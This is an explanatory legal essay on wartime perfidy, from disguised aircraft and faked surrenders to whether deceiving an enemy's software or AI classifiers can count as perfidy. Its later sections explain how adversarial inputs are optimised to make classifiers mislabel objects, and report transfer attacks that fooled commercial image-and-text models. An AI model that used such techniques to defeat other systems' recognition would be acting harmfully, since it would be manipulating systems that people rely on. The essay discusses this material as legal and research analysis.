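Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, told the Times that the attack was a war crime if the disguise kept the people on the boat from fleeing or surrendering. Under American manuals, perfidy includes feigning civilian status so that an enemy neglects precautions he would otherwise take. This differs slightly from the usual form, in which the victim holds his fire, and nothing suggests that anyone on the boat was about to shoot at a plane. Todd Huntley, a former legal adviser to special operations forces, accepted that such a plane might carry weapons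 for self-defense, for instance during a hostage rescue, but he considered it a violation to use the plane to attack while relying on its civilian appearance.

The Pentagon replied that every aircraft goes through a legal review before it enters service, and the White House said that the strike was fully consistent with the law of armed conflict. Neither reply addresses how the military used this plane that day. *Perfidious planes?* (2026), a commentary on a Duke University website, makes the better objection that the press accounts left out the need to prove a specific intent to betray the adversary's confidence. A plane can look civilian even if nobody meant to exploit its appearance.

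Geoffrey Corn, a former Army lawyer who wrote *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, suggested testing for that intent by asking whether there was a credible reason for using an unmarked plane other than to gain an advantage from its civilian look. The plane already had its civilian paint before the operation, according to the Post, and belonged to a fleet the Air Force keeps for situations when military grey would be a disadvantage. That explains the paint, but not why commanders chose this plane to attack a small boat. Just Security found it difficult to see any operational merit in the choice.

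Later strikes used recognisable military aircraft, including Reaper drones. This suggests that the disguise was unnecessary, which makes it harder to explain innocently. But it also weakens the link between the disguise and the deaths, since a recognisable military plane might have killed the people on the boat too. The boat had also turned back towards Venezuela, apparently after those on board saw the aircraft, so they may not have trusted it. On the public evidence, the accusation is serious but unproved.

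The disguise may also have mattered in the second strike. Shortly before it, the two survivors looked up and waved their arms. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told lawmakers that he had looked for signs of surrender, such as a waved cloth or raised arms, and had not interpreted the waving as surrender. If the plane looked civilian, the men may have been asking it for help. The law of war forbids attacks on the shipwrecked whether or not they have surrendered.

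All of this assumes that there was a war. The administration says the president determined that the United States is in an armed conflict with a secret list of 24 gangs and cartels. Most specialists reject this, including Huntley and Corn, and Just Security calls the claim "simply wrong". Without an armed conflict, neither the ban on perfidy nor the permission to kill enemy fighters applies. The strikes would then be what Human Rights Watch, in *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026), calls extrajudicial executions, regardless of how the plane was painted. The perfidy argument is therefore mainly useful against the administration's position, because it suggests that the first strike may have been a crime even if there was a war.

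### Three cases from Ukraine and the West Bank

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. In it he appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The video was crude, the government had warned of something like it two weeks earlier, and Zelensky denied it within hours. There is no sign that any unit surrendered because of it.

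Even if the video had fooled soldiers, it would probably have been a ruse rather than perfidy. A soldier who believed it would have been wrong about his own president's orders, as if he had obeyed a false radio message. He would also have expected the Russians to treat him as a prisoner of war, but they would have betrayed that expectation only by denying him that treatment. If Russian commanders had planned from the start to shoot the men who surrendered, the video would have been part of a perfidious killing.

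Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, takes a broader view of perfidy. He argues that a faked video of a unit surrendering could be perfidious if that unit then attacks, and so could a false medical evacuation call. Both fit Article 37 because each involves a false claim to legal protection. But he also includes a faked order from a commander that sends troops to a position where the enemy kills or captures them, which goes too far because such an order is an ordinary ruse. A faked ceasefire announcement is harder to classify, for the same reason that a broken truce is.

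In November 2022, a video from the village of Makiivka in eastern Ukraine showed Russian soldiers coming out of a building and lying face down in front of Ukrainian troops. Another man then came out shooting. Later footage showed the men on the ground dead. Russia accused Ukraine of executing prisoners, while Ukrainian officials said the Russians had staged the surrender. The video does not show whether the men on the ground knew what the gunman would do. If they did not know, their surrender was genuine and only he broke the rules. Even if they knew, nobody was entitled to shoot them once they were under control.

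In January 2024, Israeli forces disguised as medical staff and civilians entered a hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank, and killed three Palestinian men. Israel said the men belonged to a militant cell planning an attack. A group of United Nations experts said the disguise appeared to make the killings perfidy. A possible defence is that the disguise deceived the hospital's staff and visitors but not the men themselves, who were reportedly asleep. This argument has some support in the text of Article 37, which refers to the confidence of an adversary. It is much weaker as a matter of policy, because after such a raid armed men guarding a ward have reason to suspect every doctor who walks in.

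### Why there are so few prosecutions

Courts have tried so few people for perfidy that basic questions about the crime remain open. One of them, according to *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, is whether someone who only helps with the deception is guilty.

The main obstacle to prosecution is proving intent. A prosecutor must show that the fighter meant to exploit the enemy's respect for the law, and the evidence is often in orders that only the fighter's side holds. A fighter caught in civilian clothes can say that he was hiding or had lost his uniform, and Corn argues that fighting out of uniform is not in itself a war crime. The harm requirement also makes proof harder, because the people who were deceived may be dead and unable to testify about what they believed.

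Even a strong accusation of perfidy can take a long time to reach trial. In October 2000, two men in a small boat drew alongside the American destroyer *Cole* in the harbour of Aden, waved in a friendly way and set off a hidden bomb, killing 17 sailors. The United States accuses Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi held at Guantánamo Bay, of organising the attack, and has charged him with perfidy and other crimes before a military commission. More than twenty years after the bombing, he had not stood trial. In 2023 a military judge excluded his later confession because the CIA had tortured him. His lawyers also dispute that the United States and al-Qaeda were at war at the time, and critics now raise the same kind of objection about the boat strikes.

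In January 2000, before the plot against the *Cole*, attackers tried to bomb another destroyer, *The Sullivans*, in the same harbour, but their overloaded boat sank before reaching the ship. The failed attack was not prohibited perfidy under Article 37.

Corn wants to close this gap by recognising a crime of attempted perfidy. He argues that perfidy is wrong because it abuses the enemy's respect for the law, whether or not anybody dies. Prosecutors would still have to prove a specific intent to inflict immediate harm, so being captured out of uniform would not be enough. He concedes that trials would remain rare, but thinks the greater benefit would come from getting commanders to focus on the disguise itself, which they can forbid and punish before anyone is hurt.

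Existing law already narrows the gap. The Rome Statute has a general provision on attempts, which could cover a treacherous killing that fails, and the American law on military commissions also punishes attempts. Intent would be no easier to prove under a separate offence, and might be harder, because a court could not infer the plan from a completed attack. Corn's argument is therefore stronger as a proposal for military orders and training than as a way to convict more people.

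### What keeps the ban alive

Since trials are so rare, fear of punishment cannot be the main reason armies refrain from perfidy. Morrow's data suggest that they fear retaliation, which deters best when both sides have accepted the same rule and can recognise a violation. Adam Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* tested whether public opinion adds to the pressure to comply, and found qualified support for the idea that democracies obey when they expect the enemy to. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* argues that states at war are more likely to spare civilians when they expect outsiders to coerce them if they do not. Neither work tested perfidy, so extending their findings to it is a reasonable guess.

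Discipline matters as well, because one soldier who misuses a white flag can undo his army's good conduct. But discipline only helps if the government wants the rule kept. In Morrow's data, compliance was low or absent in 33% of cases where individuals committed the violations on their own, and in 58% of cases where violations were state policy.

The threat of retaliation does little to protect people who cannot retaliate. Morrow found only seven cases, all concerning the wounded, in which one side chose to keep treating its enemies humanely despite frequent major violations by the other. People in a small boat under an armed plane cannot threaten to retaliate, so they depend on the attacker's own officers, lawyers and legislators for protection. According to the Times, the administration excluded many of the military lawyers who would normally have helped plan the boat strikes. Members of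 Congress heard about the question of perfidy only behind closed doors, because the aircraft is classified. The military switched to recognisable aircraft after the first strike, but its reasons are not public.

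## Is it perfidy if only a machine is deceived?

Under Article 37, perfidy involves inviting "the confidence of an adversary" to "lead him to believe" that the law protects either the deceiver or the adversary. When software decides whether to hold fire, there may be no person whose beliefs are affected. Lawyers disagree about whether deceiving only the software can be perfidy, and much of the argument goes back to an example about a pacemaker.

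### The pacemaker

The *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law of cyber warfare by a group of experts, was published in 2013 and enlarged as *Tallinn Manual 2.0* in 2017. In one of its examples, attackers know that an enemy commander has a pacemaker. They write malware that can disrupt its rhythm and that falsely identifies itself as coming from a legitimate medical source. The enemy's network accepts the identification, and the commander has a heart attack. According to the first edition, as reproduced in the Infosec Institute's *Jus in Cyber Bello*, a majority of the experts thought that the attackers had betrayed the confidence of the enemy's computer system and so violated the rule against perfidy. The others held that confidence "presupposes human involvement".

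An enemy commander is a lawful target, so the attackers could have bombed his headquarters without raising any question of perfidy. The dispute is only about the false medical identification.

The majority's view carries limited weight. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is, according to its introduction, only an expression of expert opinion. It also presents the wartime rules, carried over from the first edition with some changes, as the views of the group that wrote that edition, so the two editions do not provide independent support for the majority's view.

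The CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a worked example for lawyers, describes a commander with diabetes who wears an insulin pump that a doctor can adjust remotely. Enemy hackers send malware that authenticates itself as a medical provider, and the pump delivers a fatal overdose. The hackers have exploited the protected status of medical services and killed an adversary, which meets two of the conditions for perfidy. But nobody on the commander's side made any judgement, and the CCDCOE leaves open whether this is perfidy because the answer depends on what "confidence" means.

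### The case for requiring a deceived human

Price, a lawyer in the U.S. Marine Corps, defends the minority's view, first from the wording of Article 37. Price argues that an adversary may be one soldier, a unit or a whole army, but not a tank or a computer. Confidence means trust, and both trust and belief are hard to attribute to a machine that only stores and processes information. The Elements of Crimes, which guide the judges of the International Criminal Court, and the American statute on military commissions are more explicit than Article 37, since both refer to inviting the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

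The law of war also classes everything as either a person or an object, and Price argues that a computer system can be at most an object. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, and nobody can kill or injure an object.

This shows only that a computer cannot be the victim of perfidy. In the pacemaker case the victim is a man, and it is unsettled whether deceiving his side's equipment counts as deceiving his side. The Tallinn experts accept that the person deceived need not be the person killed. For example, a unit might email a false offer to surrender and then ambush the soldiers who come to accept it. This can be perfidy even if those soldiers never heard of the email, but somebody on their side must have read it.

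Price adds that even if a computer could judge who has legal protection, the law would not recognise its decision, and the commander would remain responsible. But the other side can reasonably argue that if the commander answers for the machine's decision, the commander should also count as the person misled when the enemy corrupts it.

Price also opposes changing the rule, partly because other rules already provide much of the same protection. Armies must respect the computers of medical units, may attack only military objectives, and must weigh the expected harm to civilians. The rules on emblems forbid many false claims to protection. Where those rules fit cyberspace badly, Price would widen them. They would then cover, for instance, an email that falsely appears to come from the ICRC's own domain, a case on which the Tallinn experts also disagreed.

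In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese point out that the ban on misusing protective emblems is absolute, so it should make no difference whether the misuse deceives a person or an AI system. But the CCDCOE finds no misuse of an emblem in the insulin-pump case, so if that killing is not perfidy, the emblem rules do not make it unlawful either.

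Henderson and colleagues describe a similar gap. The rules cover emblems, signs and signals, but not every way of feigning protection, so a soldier who merely says he is from the ICRC does not violate them. An army that alters the enemy's targeting database to show a logistics headquarters as a hospital may not violate them either, unless the database marks hospitals with the emblem itself.

Price also objects that nobody could obey a wider rule online. A soldier in a town can hide against a wall without posing as a civilian, but malware can hide only by imitating harmless civilian code, because almost everything around it is civilian. By one estimate that Price cites, about 98% of the American government's communications travel over networks that civilians own and operate. Computers can't distinguish malware that is blending into this background from malware that is claiming civilian status.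 A rule against deceiving computers in this way would forbid most cyber operations, and Price expects that states would ignore it.

There is also a problem of principle. The pacemaker accepted the malware because the file met the conditions the device checked, not because the device took the file for something the law protects. A manufacturer could program the device to record "Update accepted due to civilian, non-combatant status", but as Price notes, the device would work exactly as before.

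Finally, Price argues that a wider rule would not serve the ban's two purposes, keeping peace possible and protecting people outside the fighting. In Price's view, it would only let armies trust their own computers more, and armies should guard those computers themselves, as they guard their passwords.

### The same malware, with and without a tap

Price admits that the results of this view can look arbitrary. Suppose a pacemaker installs an update only after its owner accepts it on a phone. Malware posing as an update then deceives the owner, and using it to kill him is perfidy. If the pacemaker installs updates automatically, killing him with the same malware is not perfidy. On Price's view, it is also not perfidy if the malware first switches the setting from manual to automatic, so that the owner never has a chance to notice the fraud.

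Price replies that the wrong lies in the deception, not the death, because the man was a lawful target. If nobody was deceived, the death does not make people trust one another's messages less.

This reply works only if nobody finds out how the man died. If an army discovers that the enemy used false medical signals to carry out an attack, its officers will distrust the next medical signal, whether the false ones deceived a sentry or a sensor. Price's argument is more convincing for pacemakers, because a commander can stop trusting software updates without losing trust in any protection under the law of war.

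### Can software hold a belief?

*Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, an August 2025 commentary by Velenczei, asks the same question about autonomous weapons. Its example comes from *AI Warfare and the Law*, a book by Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer. An army programs a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag. The enemy shows one, then attacks the army's soldiers while the weapon holds fire. The enemy has invited confidence, but Velenczei doubts that the weapon can have any.

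She wrote that lawyers generally take belief, confidence and trust to require a conscious mind. AI systems lack intuition and empathy and can misread a social situation. She cited Vestrucci, Lumbreras and Oviedo, who find that AI systems come close to some parts of believing, such as forming an expectation from a recurring pattern, but cannot yet form beliefs. She concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 is "highly limited, if not impossible, under current understandings". She thought remotely operated weapons were an easier case, because the enemy deceives the operator through the machine.

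Some of these reasons would also rule out cases in which a human is deceived. Article 37 does not require empathy. A sentry who spares a man with a white flag only because the regulations require it, without feeling anything for him, has still been deceived if the flag is false. Philosophers also dispute whether belief requires consciousness. Functionalists define a belief by its causes and effects. On that account, a system that classifies someone as surrendering and holds fire for that reason has at least something like a belief.

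Boothby treats the question as unsettled. Slides presenting the book list the meaning of "think, confidence, belief" as still in progress and flag "determine" as a word that can make machines sound human.

A year before Velenczei, Kwik (2024) reached a similar view in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, which examined measures that cause an enemy's AI to misclassify what it senses. Kwik preferred to read "adversary" as meaning a human, because "machines cannot be fooled into anything" and only execute their programming. The article also considered treating the AI as an extension of the will of the army that uses it, so that whoever fools the system fools the army. Kwik thought perfidy would be easier to argue if a human operator cancels a strike after the system wrongly reports that the target is protected.

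### The convoy and functional reliance

In June 2026, Kwik and Velenczei took the other side in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. Writing with Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, they argued that deceiving a machine can be perfidy even if it deceives no human.

Their scenario begins at dusk on a contested highway. An AI surveillance system detects a convoy and classifies it as medical because the vehicles are sending recognised humanitarian transponder codes, moving as an evacuation would, and emitting digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. The system recommends holding fire, and a second system that controls the weapons accepts the classification and withholds permission to strike. A few minutes later the uncrewed vehicles release loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target.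 The defenders are unprepared and suffer casualties.

White, Kwik and Velenczei call this AI-to-AI perfidy and define it by four elements:

- one side simulates a machine-readable sign of protected status;
- it designs the deception to exploit the way the enemy's AI recognises such signs, whether or not the deception could also fool people;
- the enemy's system responds as the law requires, for example by holding fire or changing the route of its forces;
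- the deceiver exploits that response to harm people.

The intent must belong to the humans who design, deploy or direct the deceiving system, so the definition leaves out deception that no human planned.

The three authors say that a fooled AI system neither believes nor trusts. They ask whether the signal caused the defenders' software to act as the law requires towards someone with protected status. If it did, they hold that the software relied on the signal in the way that matters for perfidy, a view known as functional reliance. They reason that the ban exists to keep protective signals dependable, and that an ambulance needs its signal to work whether a soldier or a sensor receives it.

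Functional reliance depends on why an attacker holds fire, as well as whether it does. In another case from *Scenario 15*, hackers swap the symbols on an enemy's electronic map, and its pilots call off an attack because they think the troops below are their own. The CCDCOE does not regard this as perfidy, because IHL does not protect soldiers from their own side's fire. The answer should be the same if software calls off the attack.

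Functional reliance is also narrower than the view of the Tallinn majority. The pacemaker accepted a file, but it did not spare anyone, and the law of war did not require it to accept updates. Under the functional test, it is therefore hard to identify a lawful restraint that the attackers exploited. For the same reason, Price's point about the pacemaker's records does not apply to the convoy, where the label "medical" determines the outcome. If the surveillance system had applied the label "military" instead, the weapons might have fired.

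Price's argument about camouflage does not easily apply here either. Malware may have to look civilian to work at all, but a column of military vehicles can hide by travelling at night, under netting or behind smoke, without sending a medical code.

### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei base their main practical argument on what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably an army's AI spares protected people and things, as the law requires, the more reliably an enemy can stop it from firing by faking protected status. If the law allowed such fakes, armies would have a strong incentive to make their systems ignore protective signals or give them less weight, and real ambulances would be in more danger.

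Human soldiers face the same problem, since those who respect white flags are the easiest to trick with one. White, Kwik and Velenczei think AI may make it worse. An enemy can study a system that always applies the same rule and find out what triggers it. Some writers expect machines to be harder to deceive because the sight of wounded people does not move them, but White, Kwik and Velenczei answer that an enemy would exploit the machine's consistency, not emotion.

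An army can also copy a successful deception across a fleet. One software update could put a false medical code on hundreds of vehicles overnight, whereas every false surrender needs soldiers willing to take part.

Price anticipated much of this argument in 2020. If soldiers could legally wear stickers that an autonomous weapon classifies as a red cross, Price argued, armies might give up weapons that are better than people at sparing civilians, or might loosen the weapons' standards. But Price proposed extending the rule on emblems to cover images designed to look like an emblem to a machine.

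The paradox is therefore a good reason to forbid the convoy's deception, but it doesn't show that the deception is perfidy. False transponder codes may already violate Article 38 if they are among the signals that the treaties provide for. The perfidy rule would add most to Article 38 where a deceiver uses no recognised signal, for instance by making vehicles move like an evacuation or adding them to a register of protected vehicles.

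A legal ban removes armies' incentive to distrust protective signals only if they expect their enemies to obey it. An army that expects cheating may reprogram its systems to discount those signals, whether or not the deception legally counts as perfidy.

### Why two of the authors changed their position

The 2026 article changes the legal test from what happens inside the machine to what the signal makes the machine do. It reports no discovery about what AI systems can believe. It does not discuss its authors' earlier views, though it cites Kwik's 2024 article on the gap that a strict reading would leave.

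Velenczei laid the groundwork for this in 2025, when she noted an emerging debate about whether the law should treat an AI system's "functional decision-making" as a form of belief and called for IHL's protective purposes to be re-examined. Her earlier conclusion was about what current understandings allowed, whereas the later article claims that existing law, read in light of its purpose, already covers the convoy.

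Kwik's change is sharper, because in the 2024 article Kwik considered treating the machine as an extension of the army and preferred the human reading. But Kwik offered those remarks as preliminary thoughts in an article mainly about something else, and said that the answer depended on how one interprets "adversary". The 2026 article adopts much of the argument that Kwik had set aside, treating machines that stand in for human decision-makers as extensions of human decision-making.

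### Three versions of the convoy

The table compares the two readings by varying how much the defenders' officers take part. It assumes that the convoy's commanders planned the deception and that the convoy's drones kill soldiers.

| Human role on the defending side | If perfidy requires a deceived human | If functional reliance is enough |
|---|---|---|
| An officer must approve each shot, sees the convoy marked "medical" and refuses | Perfidy | Perfidy |
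| An officer must approve each shot, but the system never proposes the convoy as a target | Not perfidy | Perfidy |
| A supervisor sees the marking and lets the convoy pass | Perfidy | Perfidy |
| A supervisor could intervene but does not notice the convoy | Not perfidy | Perfidy |
| No human takes part | Not perfidy | Perfidy |

If an officer sees the marking and refuses to fire, the officer has been deceived, and the software has only relayed the false marking, as a telescope would. A prosecutor might still struggle because, as Price notes, the Elements of Crimes and the American statute apparently require the person deceived and the person killed to be the same. If the officer is at a distant command post and survives the attack that kills the soldiers on the road, the attackers could have violated Article 37 without committing the crime as either text defines it.

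Even if an officer must approve each shot, the convoy may not deceive a human, because the officer may never review the system's decisions not to shoot. A system meant to save time would probably show the officer possible targets and filter out ambulances. The convoy would then pass without anyone forming a belief about it, although the army could truthfully say that a human controlled every use of force.

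It can be hard to prove whether a human supervisor was deceived, because he may be watching dozens of vehicles on a screen. He was deceived if he looked at the convoy, read "medical" and let it pass. But if he was looking at another part of the map, he was not deceived, and the killing was not perfidy on the human-confidence reading. A court might have to establish where he was looking, perhaps after the attack had killed him.

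If no human takes part, the human-confidence reading seems to rule out perfidy. But a convoy using false medical codes may still deceive the commander who ordered the system to spare vehicles with such codes, expecting them usually to be genuine. This argument strains the text of Article 37 less than treating the machine itself as the adversary. One objection is that the commander never formed a belief about this convoy, and Article 37 does not describe a general expectation about codes. The objection has force, but it could also be made about many standing orders that soldiers carry out without consulting anyone.

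The attackers do the same thing in every row of the table, and they will often not know which row applies. If perfidy requires a deceived human, whether their conduct is lawful depends on how the enemy staffs its command posts. A cautious legal adviser would forbid the plan in case a person was watching, but a less cautious one could approve it against an enemy known to be fully automated. The ban would therefore weaken as armies handed more decisions to machines.

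If the drones destroy only uncrewed guns, both readings again lead to the same result. The ban does not apply, because neither reading extends it to property damage. As machines do more of the fighting, this limit might exclude more false medical convoys from the ban than the dispute over confidence does.

### Remaining objections

The functional reading is hardest to defend in a criminal court. Treaties are normally interpreted according to their purpose, which supports White, Kwik and Velenczei's reading of Article 37. But the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and forbids them to extend a crime by analogy, and the Elements of Crimes refer to the belief of persons. A state could therefore be responsible for perfidy under the Protocol while nobody was guilty of treacherous killing at the International Criminal Court. The Statute's separate crime of misusing flags,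 emblems and uniforms might not apply either, because a transponder code is arguably none of these.

The older Hague ban on killing "treacherously" does not mention confidence or belief. Price accepts that the word is broad enough to cover deceiving a computer, but considers it too vague to settle the matter. By 2020, states had not used cyber weapons in armed conflict often enough to give the word an agreed meaning in cyber warfare.

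Proving intent would also be difficult, because a government could say that its convoy's behaviour was an unforeseen result of machine learning. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that testing this claim would require access to the system and knowledge of how it was designed, which the accused government is unlikely to offer. It is also unsettled who counts as the attacker when one side interferes with the other's AI. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby hopes that Kwik's newly funded project on defences against enemy AI will bring some clarity.

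The functional test also depends on how engineers define the system's categories. Suppose the defenders' system has only two, "target" and "not a target". A convoy that gets itself classified as "not a target" may have passed for an ambulance, an empty bus or a row of trees. The weapons don't fire in any of these cases, but only the ambulance and the bus have legal protection, and the system doesn't record which one the convoy passed for.

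Kwik's 2024 article suggests looking at what the deceiver was trying to achieve. Someone who deliberately makes a system output a protected label such as "civilian" shows an intent to abuse the law more clearly than someone who only tries to avoid the label "target". This test is more useful when the deceiver copies a known medical code than when the deceiver has found, by trial and error, a pattern that stops the enemy's weapons from firing but does not know why it works.

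## When does fooling an AI's sensors stop being camouflage?

A camouflage net and a false red cross can both keep an enemy from firing at a tank, but only the red cross signals that the tank is legally protected. This difference is harder to see when the enemy relies on a classifier, software that sorts sensor data into categories such as "tank" or "ambulance". A pattern that means nothing to a person may make the software overlook the tank or label it an ambulance.

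### How a pattern misleads a classifier

Developers train a modern classifier to recognise tanks by giving it labelled pictures, not a description of a tank. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until most of the labels it produces are right. As Kwik explains, the classifier then relies on whatever patterns went with each label in the training pictures, including irrelevant ones and ones that people can't see. It might cope with a heavy snowstorm but fail because of a bumper sticker. Military developers have the added problem that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are much scarcer than labelled pictures of dogs.

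An adversarial input is a pattern made to cause such a mistake. Its maker more or less runs the training procedure in reverse, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the picture. In the basic method, the maker chooses a wrong label and searches for an altered picture *x*′ that maximises

log *P*(chosen label | *x*′),

where *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. The search has to keep *x*′ within a small distance of the original picture.

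Small changes can be enough to fool a classifier because they add up. A very simple classifier might multiply each of the 150,000 numbers in a small colour picture by a weight and add up the results. If the numbers run from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, someone trying to fool it could move the total by 15 by shifting every number 0.01 in the right direction, although no single change would be noticeable. Real classifiers are more complicated, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

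Early adversarial pictures often stopped fooling classifiers when the camera moved. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) solved this by optimising one pattern over many simulated viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times from different angles. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photos, made some other mistake in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. The same classifier reliably recognised an unaltered copy. The researchers had picked "rifle" at random, and they had full access to the classifier, which an enemy would rarely have.

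### How well the trick works in 2026

A decade of research has not fixed this weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even what they call the "toy" problem of resisting small changes to an image remains largely unsolved. Attackers don't need access to the model they want to fool, because they can design a pattern on a model they can inspect and then try it on another. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports doing this against 24 image-and-text models, including 10 leading commercial ones, with a much higher average success rate than earlier methods. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants.

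In these tests the attacker edits the image file, but a tank crew can only change the tank itself. A printed pattern must still work after printing, in different weather and at a distance from the camera. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide cars from an older detector whose workings they knew completely. On a computer, strips placed around the car worked best and cut the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by about 86%. Outdoors, a printed sheet on the roof worked better than the strips because it stayed in view.

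Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) are more sceptical in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed roof stickers within the limits of a real printer and an overhead camera, and compared each with a control sticker of the same size. In simulation, the adversarial pattern fooled object detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than the control did. Much of an attack's apparent success may therefore come from simply covering part of the vehicle. The printed stickers had no detectable effect, but the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so it does not contradict the 12.1% predicted in simulation.

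Both teams were trying to hide a vehicle. Kwik notes that getting a classifier to label it as a specific protected thing is usually harder, because any other error counts as a failure. The turtle shows that this can be done at close range against a known classifier.

Armies already use cruder patterns. In June 2026, as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles, Russian trucks appeared in zebra stripes. According to TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones*, Russia had used a similar tactic on valuable aircraft to confuse missiles that find targets by matching images. Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says the stripes make the trucks look different from the pictures used to train the drones' classifier. He expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief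 shelf life", since the other side can retrain its software on pictures of the newly painted trucks.

Another expert, De Cubber, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that developers keep such software narrow on purpose, so that a system trained on military buses does not mistake school buses for military ones. That narrowness may also be why the software fails to recognize a striped army truck.

### What a person sees and what a machine reads

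An army that paints zebra stripes on a truck is not claiming, to a person or a machine, that the truck has legal protection. Other deceptions involve making that claim to a person but not a machine, or the reverse. The table sorts four of these, each used by an army to protect its own military vehicles or aircraft.

| | The machine reads a claim to protection | The machine reads no claim to protection |
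|---|---|---|
| A person sees a claim to protection | A false medical transponder code that an operator's screen shows as "medical": improper use if the code is a recognised signal; perfidy if followed by a deadly attack | A red cross painted on a tank, facing a radar-guided weapon: improper use of an emblem; perfidy only if it also makes a person hold fire and a deadly attack follows |
| A person sees no claim to protection | Noise that a classifier reads as an ambulance: probably not improper use of an emblem; disputed whether it is perfidy if followed by a deadly attack | A pattern that merely hides a tank: a ruse, even if a deadly attack follows |

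Hiding a tank from the enemy's AI is the easiest case. It remains a ruse even if the tank then opens fire, just as painting the tank white in snow does. Kwik cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare that lists "false electronic, optical or acoustic means" among lawful ruses, and thinks this describes adversarial inputs well. The crew usually can't see what label the enemy's system gives the tank. If the label happens to be "ambulance", a crew that only wanted to avoid "tank" still did not intend to abuse the law.

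Painting a red cross on a tank is unlawful, whatever kind of sensor the enemy uses. But radar does not register paint, so a radar-guided weapon will fire anyway, and the tank's crew has no restraint to exploit. If a soldier sees the cross and lowers his weapon, killing him would be perfidy. A painted cross also does not protect a genuine ambulance from a sensor that cannot detect it.

An annex to Additional Protocol I allows medical aircraft to identify themselves by radar transponder, so a bomber that sends a false medical code misuses a recognised signal. It is less clear whether the annex covers codes sent by trucks. White, Kwik and Velenczei's Lieber Institute article treats a pilot who deceives air defences with protected signals during a deadly bombing run as a plain case of perfidy. If only a machine processes the signal and no operator sees it, whether the attack is perfidy depends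 on functional reliance, the view that it is enough for the system to hold fire because of the signal. Misusing the signal is unlawful either way.

White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a system that broadcasts what seems to be random noise but that the enemy's classifier identifies as a medical convoy. This case is harder to classify because the noise contains no recognised signal. Price proposes extending the emblem rules to images that look like an emblem to a machine, but that would not clearly cover such noise. The noise may still deceive a person if an officer sees the label "medical" and holds fire.

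A rough test is whether the deception would still work against an enemy that ignored the law of war. A pattern that hides a tank would, because the enemy can't target a tank it hasn't found. Noise that imitates an ambulance would fail against an army that shoots at ambulances, so it is not camouflage, whatever a court would call it. The test separates deceptions about what is there from deceptions that exploit legal restraint. The legal test also requires intent and harm.

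How an adversarial input was made may help to prove intent, because its maker has to tell the software what to aim for. Woo and Lee minimised the detector's confidence that any vehicle was present, while Athalye and colleagues maximised the probability of "rifle". If investigators ever obtained an army's files, they might likewise learn whether its engineers were aiming for "not a tank" or for "ambulance".

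Kwik also describes a pattern that makes a system detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound. The system cancels its strike because the estimated civilian death toll is too high. Human shielding is unlawful, but Kwik's first instinct is that this does not count as shielding, because no real civilian is in danger. Kwik compares it to spreading a rumour that civilians live beside an arms depot. But the trick works only against an army that tries to spare civilians. If the garrison uses the pause to kill enemy soldiers, there is a fair argument that this is perfidy, since the text of Article 37 does not require the protected person to be the deceiver.

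### Hiding in civilian traffic

Price objected to a wider perfidy rule on the grounds that malware has little to hide behind except civilian code. States also have strong reasons to hide it, because once a cyber weapon is noticed, it may become useless and the enemy may copy it. Price gives the example of Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel built to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It may have taken a team of experts almost a year to write, but a few weeks after its discovery a blogger had posted a guide to building it.

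The drafters of Article 37 faced a similar difficulty with clothes. The ICRC's draft listed disguising combatants "in civilian clothing" as an example of perfidy. States worried that this wording might serve as an excuse to deny captured fighters prisoner-of-war rights, so the final text refers to feigning civilian status instead. It separates wearing civilian clothes from posing as a civilian, a distinction that Price thinks does not hold for software.

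Making code look civilian doesn't necessarily amount to claiming civilian status. Armies use commercial software too, so a file's resemblance to a printer driver doesn't show whether the law protects it. The enemy's system lets the file in because it looks routine, and would do so even if the enemy had no respect for civilians, so by the rough test above the disguise is camouflage.

According to Henderson and colleagues, the *Tallinn Manual* draws a similar line. An army may leave its networks unmarked and may launch cyber attacks through ordinary civilian networks, but it may not use a hospital's network. Falsely marking a military website or internet address as civilian would be perfidious because, unlike leaving a network unmarked, it makes a false claim to the enemy.

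Metadata, such as the size, timing and destination of messages, is a borderline case. White, Kwik and Velenczei point out that a defensive AI agent might treat a connection as protected because its metadata resembles a humanitarian organisation's, even though nobody has sent an emblem or a recognised signal. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether using a false ICRC email address misuses the emblem, so imitating a pattern of traffic probably does not.

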